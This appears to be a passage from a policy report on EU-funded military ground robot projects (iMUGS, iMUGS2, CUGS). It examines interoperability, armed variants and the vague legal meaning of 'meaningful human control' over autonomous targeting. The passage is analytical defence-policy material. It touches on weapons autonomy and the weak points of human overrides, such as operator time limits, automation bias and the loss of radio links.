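Some of that delay comes from the way the EU awards grants. Clapp (2025), in *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*, reports that the June 2025 evaluation found that the Fund had reduced duplication and encouraged cooperation across Europe, but called for simpler procedures. According to the European Commission's *Commission mobilises €910 million to boost European defence and close capability gaps* (2025), Ukrainian companies could be associated with projects for the first time in the 2024 round. None of the 29 named partners in iMUGS2 is Ukrainian, although the consortium says it will use lessons from the war in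 Ukraine and that several partners' systems are deployed there.

The case for buying quickly is strongest for simple transport. Lieutenant Colonel Sven Bjerke of FFI, a partner in iMUGS2, says the technology is already good enough to carry loads on fixed roads or routes. An army that needs to move ammunition and wounded soldiers along a known track does not have to wait until 2030 for swarming. It would also learn more from using the vehicles every day than from a development project with three major demonstrations.

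Common standards matter more when vehicles from different makers have to work together. In February 2026, nine countries tested armed ground robots in Norway under CUGS, the European Defence Agency's separate €35.5 million project. FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* reports that some vehicles and subsystems could not communicate with the system controlling the operation, so engineers had to build "bridges" between them. David Kolden, who coordinated the demonstration, said that even agreeing on what words meant took a lot of time. Interference also disrupted the radio links before the event, although nobody was trying to jam them.

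Integration work grows quickly as armies add equipment. Suppose six makers each use their own interface and four armies each have their own control software. Connecting every vehicle to every control system would take 24 adapters. With one shared interface, each maker and each army would adapt its own system once, for a total of ten adaptations. Armies could also lend vehicles to allies more easily.

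Bjerke says that connecting different systems will remain difficult unless manufacturers use open standards. This supports the aim of iMUGS2, but the project may not produce the standard that everyone adopts. CUGS has developed its own requirements and standards for a common architecture. Shephard's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* reports that NATO researchers are also looking for common standards for allied forces. If these efforts lead to different standards, armies will still need adapters.

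Another drawback of waiting is that by 2030 armies may already own many robots with interfaces that only the maker can change, and converting them could be expensive. Governments could reduce that risk by buying transport robots now and requiring manufacturers to provide open control interfaces and allow later software changes. They could then start using the vehicles while iMUGS2 works on the harder problem of getting mixed teams to operate together.

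## Do the projects lead to armed vehicles, and who would decide to fire?

iMUGS2 has to involve weapons. In its 2024 call, the European Commission required a system of ground robots "with lethal effectors", and an effector is anything that acts on a target, such as a gun or a missile. The first project was mostly about driving, swarming and communications, and the accounts of its demonstrations describe no weapon that picked its own target. It is less clear who would decide to fire in iMUGS2. EU law keeps the European Defence Fund from paying for certain weapons that attack people without "meaningful human control", but it does not define that control.

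Discussions of military robots often run together three different things:

- **A self-driving vehicle** finds its own way across the ground. It may carry nothing more dangerous than water.
- **A remotely fired weapon** sits on a vehicle while a person elsewhere looks through its camera, chooses a target and fires. The vehicle underneath may or may not drive itself.
- **An autonomous weapon** selects and engages targets itself, so nobody chooses the particular person or object it hits.

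Most of what iMUGS developed belongs to self-driving. The armed work comes mainly from Milrem and from CUGS, the European Defence Agency's separate project.

| Function | Where | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Planning routes, avoiding obstacles, sharing out scouting and supply tasks | iMUGS | Self-driving |
| Detecting people in camera images | iMUGS | Self-driving, though targeting software needs it too |
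| Finding a target for indirect fire with a tethered drone | iMUGS, Estonia | Scouting for weapons that people fire |
| Weapon station on a THeMIS | CUGS, Norway | Remotely fired weapon |
| Shotgun against drones on a THeMIS | Milrem and a Ukrainian partner | Close to an autonomous weapon, with drones as targets |
| Analysis of "a fully autonomous targeting process" | Required by the iMUGS2 call | Study of an autonomous weapon |

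### What the official papers say about weapons

Governments considered arming the vehicle from the start. PESCO's leaflet on the first iUGS project lists fire support among the uses for the vehicle's payloads, along with transport, reconnaissance and electronic warfare.

A second PESCO project began in May 2023, the month iMUGS ended. Estonia again took the lead, with eight other states as full members. According to PESCO's *Integrated Unmanned Ground Systems 2 (iUGS 2)*, the project's robots should give tanks and infantry fighting vehicles supplies and "direct support by fire". The leaflet says "meaningful human control will be guaranteed" for every payload with a lethal weapon. The next paragraph describes a system that supports the commander in armed conflict and needs "only minimum man-in-the-loop involvement".

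The two statements are compatible if people control the firing and software does most of the driving and watching. But PESCO does not make that distinction or explain what the guarantee would require of an operator. The project had produced no deliverables when the leaflet came out, so there is no design to check the guarantee against.

The 2024 call matters more for iMUGS2 because it set the conditions for its funding. Besides lethal weapons, the European Commission required an analysis of "a fully autonomous targeting process" against several types of target, with "possible solutions". Applicants also had to study the ethics and law of bringing combat robots into European armies. One aim was a defence against small drones in which the vehicle's cameras would designate the target automatically.

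The call implies that the system might start an attack by itself, because it suggests a manual function to override "the systems autonomous engagement", but it does not require a fully autonomous weapon. It gives the override as an example of how to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

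The Commission describes the override as a "human in the loop" function, but that term normally means that a person must approve before the weapon fires. An override better fits "human *on* the loop", where the weapon fires unless someone stops it.

Elsewhere the call says that the use of any effector "should" be under "appropriate human control", while sensors may operate autonomously. Because the call used "must" for compliance with the law but only "should" for human control, the consortium had to plan for lawful use but had considerable freedom over how closely a person would supervise each shot.

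### Which autonomous weapons the EU will not fund

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which governs the Fund, denies support to the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control over ...". It makes exceptions for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". The Commission repeated the exclusion in the 2024 call, so it applies to iMUGS2.

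Read literally, the word "possibility" means that a weapon that can fire by itself could still qualify for funding if a person is able to intervene, even if nobody does. The phrase "strikes against humans" leaves out weapons that attack drones or empty vehicles, and the regulation does not specify whether an attack on a tank with a crew inside counts. The regulation defines 24 terms but does not define meaningful human control.

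*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for the non-profit group Article 36, shows that an earlier draft was stricter. The Commission had mentioned lethal autonomous weapons only in the preamble. The European Parliament then proposed to exclude all those without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final text added "the possibility for", the limit to strikes against humans and the two exceptions.

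Turek, a lawyer at the Parliament writing in a personal capacity, still sees the clause as an advance. All 27 governments voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks. But the clause restricts only what the EU budget pays for, so a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

iMUGS had no equivalent rule. The law behind its funding programme, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092* (2018), excluded only products that international law prohibits. Its preamble did mention weapons designed for lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions". However, as the text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) shows, it made their eligibility "subject to developments in international law". No treaty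 specifically banned them at the time.

When Milrem signed the iMUGS grant, it promised that the system would be under "meaningful human control" and that the partners would take the ethics of robotics and AI into account (Fiorenza, *Milrem-led consortium receives EU grant to develop European standard unmanned ground system*). This went further than the programme's law, but Milrem did not explain in the announcement what such control would involve.

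The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, does not fill the gap. It exempts systems made and used only for military purposes, on the grounds that national security belongs to the member states and that international law is a better place for rules on lethal force (Finabel, 2026).

In practice, much depends on the Fund's ethics review. Applicants first assess their own project. Turek reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, they state which functions of a weapon would be autonomous, whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate, and how people would keep meaningful control of the most important decisions. The Commission screens the answers with independent experts and examines serious cases more closely. It must reject unacceptable proposals and write any conditions for sensitive work into the grant agreement.

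For iMUGS2, those answers and conditions would probably be the best evidence of who decides to fire. The regulation requires the Commission to make its ethics procedures "as transparent as possible", but does not require it to publish a project's self-assessment.

In May 2024, the European Network Against the Arms Trade (ENAAT), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents on legal and ethical checks for all 101 projects from the Fund's first two rounds. According to *The European Defence Fund* (Brunet, 2024), a report for the Spanish peace research centre Delàs, the Commission first refused access to three internal documents, then released them in August after an appeal. Brunet describes them as little more than lists of treaties and references. If so, they show which rules reviewers should consider, but not how strictly reviewers apply them.

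### Armed vehicles outside iMUGS

Milrem has been fitting weapons to THeMIS separately from the EU project. At the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2026, Milrem and the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics showed a THeMIS with a 40 mm grenade launcher at the front and, at the rear, a quadruple shotgun for shooting down drones. The shotgun stood on a raised frame so the vehicle could still carry cargo.

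In *Eurosatory 2026*, Barton (2026) reports that Frontline was testing the shotgun system to detect, track and engage drones "with as much autonomy as possible". Milrem's representative said the system could help protect supply vehicles. The companies gave no details of its sensors or performance.

Autonomy has a practical purpose here because a small attack drone may leave an operator only seconds to react. A mistake would also usually be less serious than an attack on the wrong person, although a shotgun could still hit someone nearby. The EU's exclusion probably would not prevent the Fund from supporting such a weapon, because the weapon does not target people and might also count as a defensive countermeasure.

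The five vehicles in CUGS are Milrem's THeMIS and its larger Type-X, Rheinmetall's Wiesel, Iveco's Lince 2 and Patria's AMV, according to Shephard Media's *European Defence Agency ploughs millions into autonomy for combat UGVs*. Italy leads the project, and the Italian arms company Leonardo heads its 28 industry partners.

Seven of the 13 iMUGS partners also work on CUGS: Milrem, Safran, Nexter, Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, Diehl Defence, Bittium and Belgium's Royal Military Academy. They can use what they learn about navigation, radios and control in one project in the other, though this does not mean that iMUGS money paid for weapons. The Commission wanted knowledge to pass between the projects, and its 2024 call told applicants to show how their work would complement both CUGS and the research topic behind iMUGS.

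*Combat Unmanned Ground System*, a European Defence Agency leaflet from before the project began, lists as one aim finding "the adequate level of autonomy" for an autonomous weapon system with people *on* the loop. Other aims include managing the weapons and securing communications for the "firing chain", the steps that lead to a shot.

The Fund's exclusion does not bind CUGS because it is not an EDF project, but the Agency says it will respect a non-binding 2018 resolution in which the European Parliament called for an international ban on weapons that strike without meaningful human control.

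The project's ten-day trial in February 2026 took place on a live-fire range in Norway, about 180 km north of Oslo. One of the armed vehicles was a THeMIS with a remote weapon station and a drone radar from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. FFI, which ran the event, describes a scenario in which small armed robots move through a forest to defeat an intruder and shoot down drones on the way. A larger robot supports them with a mortar, and the team controlling the robots sits in an armoured vehicle several kilometres away. The trial covered only parts of this scenario.

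FFI refers to a "gunner controlling the weapon" from another location, so a person fires the weapon on the THeMIS in Norway remotely. FFI lists doing this safely among the remaining problems. Lieutenant Colonel Bjerke said that the full scenario was still far off and that he expected robots to do logistics, surveillance and medical work before combat.

### How short is the step to an autonomous attack?

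The best-known criticism of these EU programmes concerns defence funding in general. Akkerman, Brunet and colleagues (2022) examined 34 projects from the Fund's predecessors in *Fanning the flames*, written for ENAAT, the Dutch group Stop Wapenhandel and the Transnational Institute. They found uncrewed systems in at least 12 of the projects and feared that the EU might end up funding "killer robots", "perhaps unwittingly".

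iMUGS does not appear in their summary or introduction, and it is not among the six projects that Brunet examined in 2024. Turek reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, whoever pays for them.

Applied to iMUGS, the critics' argument would be roughly that the project produced a vehicle that can carry a weapon, software that can recognise a person, and software that can send a group of vehicles on a task. By this argument, someone who connected these parts would be most of the way to building a robot that hunts people, and taxpayers would have funded much of the work.

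The point about the vehicle is hard to dispute, since Milrem itself has put weapons on THeMIS. The company responds by promising human control, but that control depends on how its customers set up and use the weapon.

Person detection is weaker evidence for the argument. De Cubber and colleagues used it to let a robot follow a soldier, which only requires software to find a person and keep track of them. A lawful attack requires much more, such as recognising that someone is a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender. But iMUGS2 is meant to close part of this gap, because the Commission asked for software that can tell enemies, allies and civilians apart. The same software could also help a human gunner avoid hitting civilians by warning when they are in the line of fire.

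On swarm tasking, De Cubber and colleagues reply that the mission planner has "meaningful human control over all aspects of the robot operations" at all times, and also that the robots carry out planned missions "totally autonomously". Control here means that a person sets the task and can step in. That is enough for delivering ammunition, the subject of their paper. If the task were to attack everyone in a village who looked armed, the same arrangement would leave the choice of each victim to the software.

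The critics' complaint about public money is partly right, because the exclusion covers only the work that the Fund pays for. It does not control what an army or a foreign customer adds to a vehicle later, and the regulation leaves export policy to national governments. But Brunet overstates the case in writing that the Fund gives the arms industry "a guarantee regarding future sales", since the states behind a project declare only an intention to buy or use the results.

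The argument is stronger against iMUGS2 than against iMUGS, which left out both the weapon and the judgement about whom to attack. iMUGS2 must include weapons, software that classifies people, and a study of autonomous targeting.

### Thirty seconds for each vehicle

Milrem's chief executive suggested that one operator could set tasks for up to 20 vehicles. If one operator had to watch 20 armed vehicles and divided ten minutes equally among them, each would get 30 seconds. With three vehicles, the number in the largest THeMIS swarm so far, each would get 200 seconds.

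Half a minute may be enough to approve a clear target, but it is not long to work out whether a man behind a wall is holding a rifle or a shovel, and whether anyone else is in the house. An operator would not divide the time equally and could concentrate on one vehicle while the others had no targets. But vehicles attacking the same position are likely to meet the enemy at about the same time. If five of them sent requests to fire within one minute, the operator would have an average of 12 seconds for each.

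If the weapons need the operator's approval to fire and the operator runs out of time, they don't fire, and the army may lose a vehicle or put its own soldiers in danger. If they fire unless the operator stops them, running out of time leaves the decision to the software. An override therefore protects people only if the operator has few enough weapons to watch.

An operator's quick approval may be a weak safeguard. Akkerman and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice instead of checking it, and say it has led armed forces to shoot down their own or allied jets. An operator who approves 50 correct suggestions in a row will probably check the next one less carefully.

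The radio link is another weak point, because an override works only if the command reaches the vehicle. The second planner on iMUGS robots allows them to carry on when the link fails. This is sensible for a robot delivering ammunition, but dangerous for a weapon that fires unless told to stop. The call does not say what an armed vehicle should do if it loses contact.

The safest rule would stop a weapon from firing when it loses contact. But an enemy could then disarm the robots by jamming them, so armies will have a strong reason to want an exception. Turek proposes that officials from the Fund explain in international talks how they apply the test of meaningful human control. They could start with the case of an armed robot that has lost its radio link.
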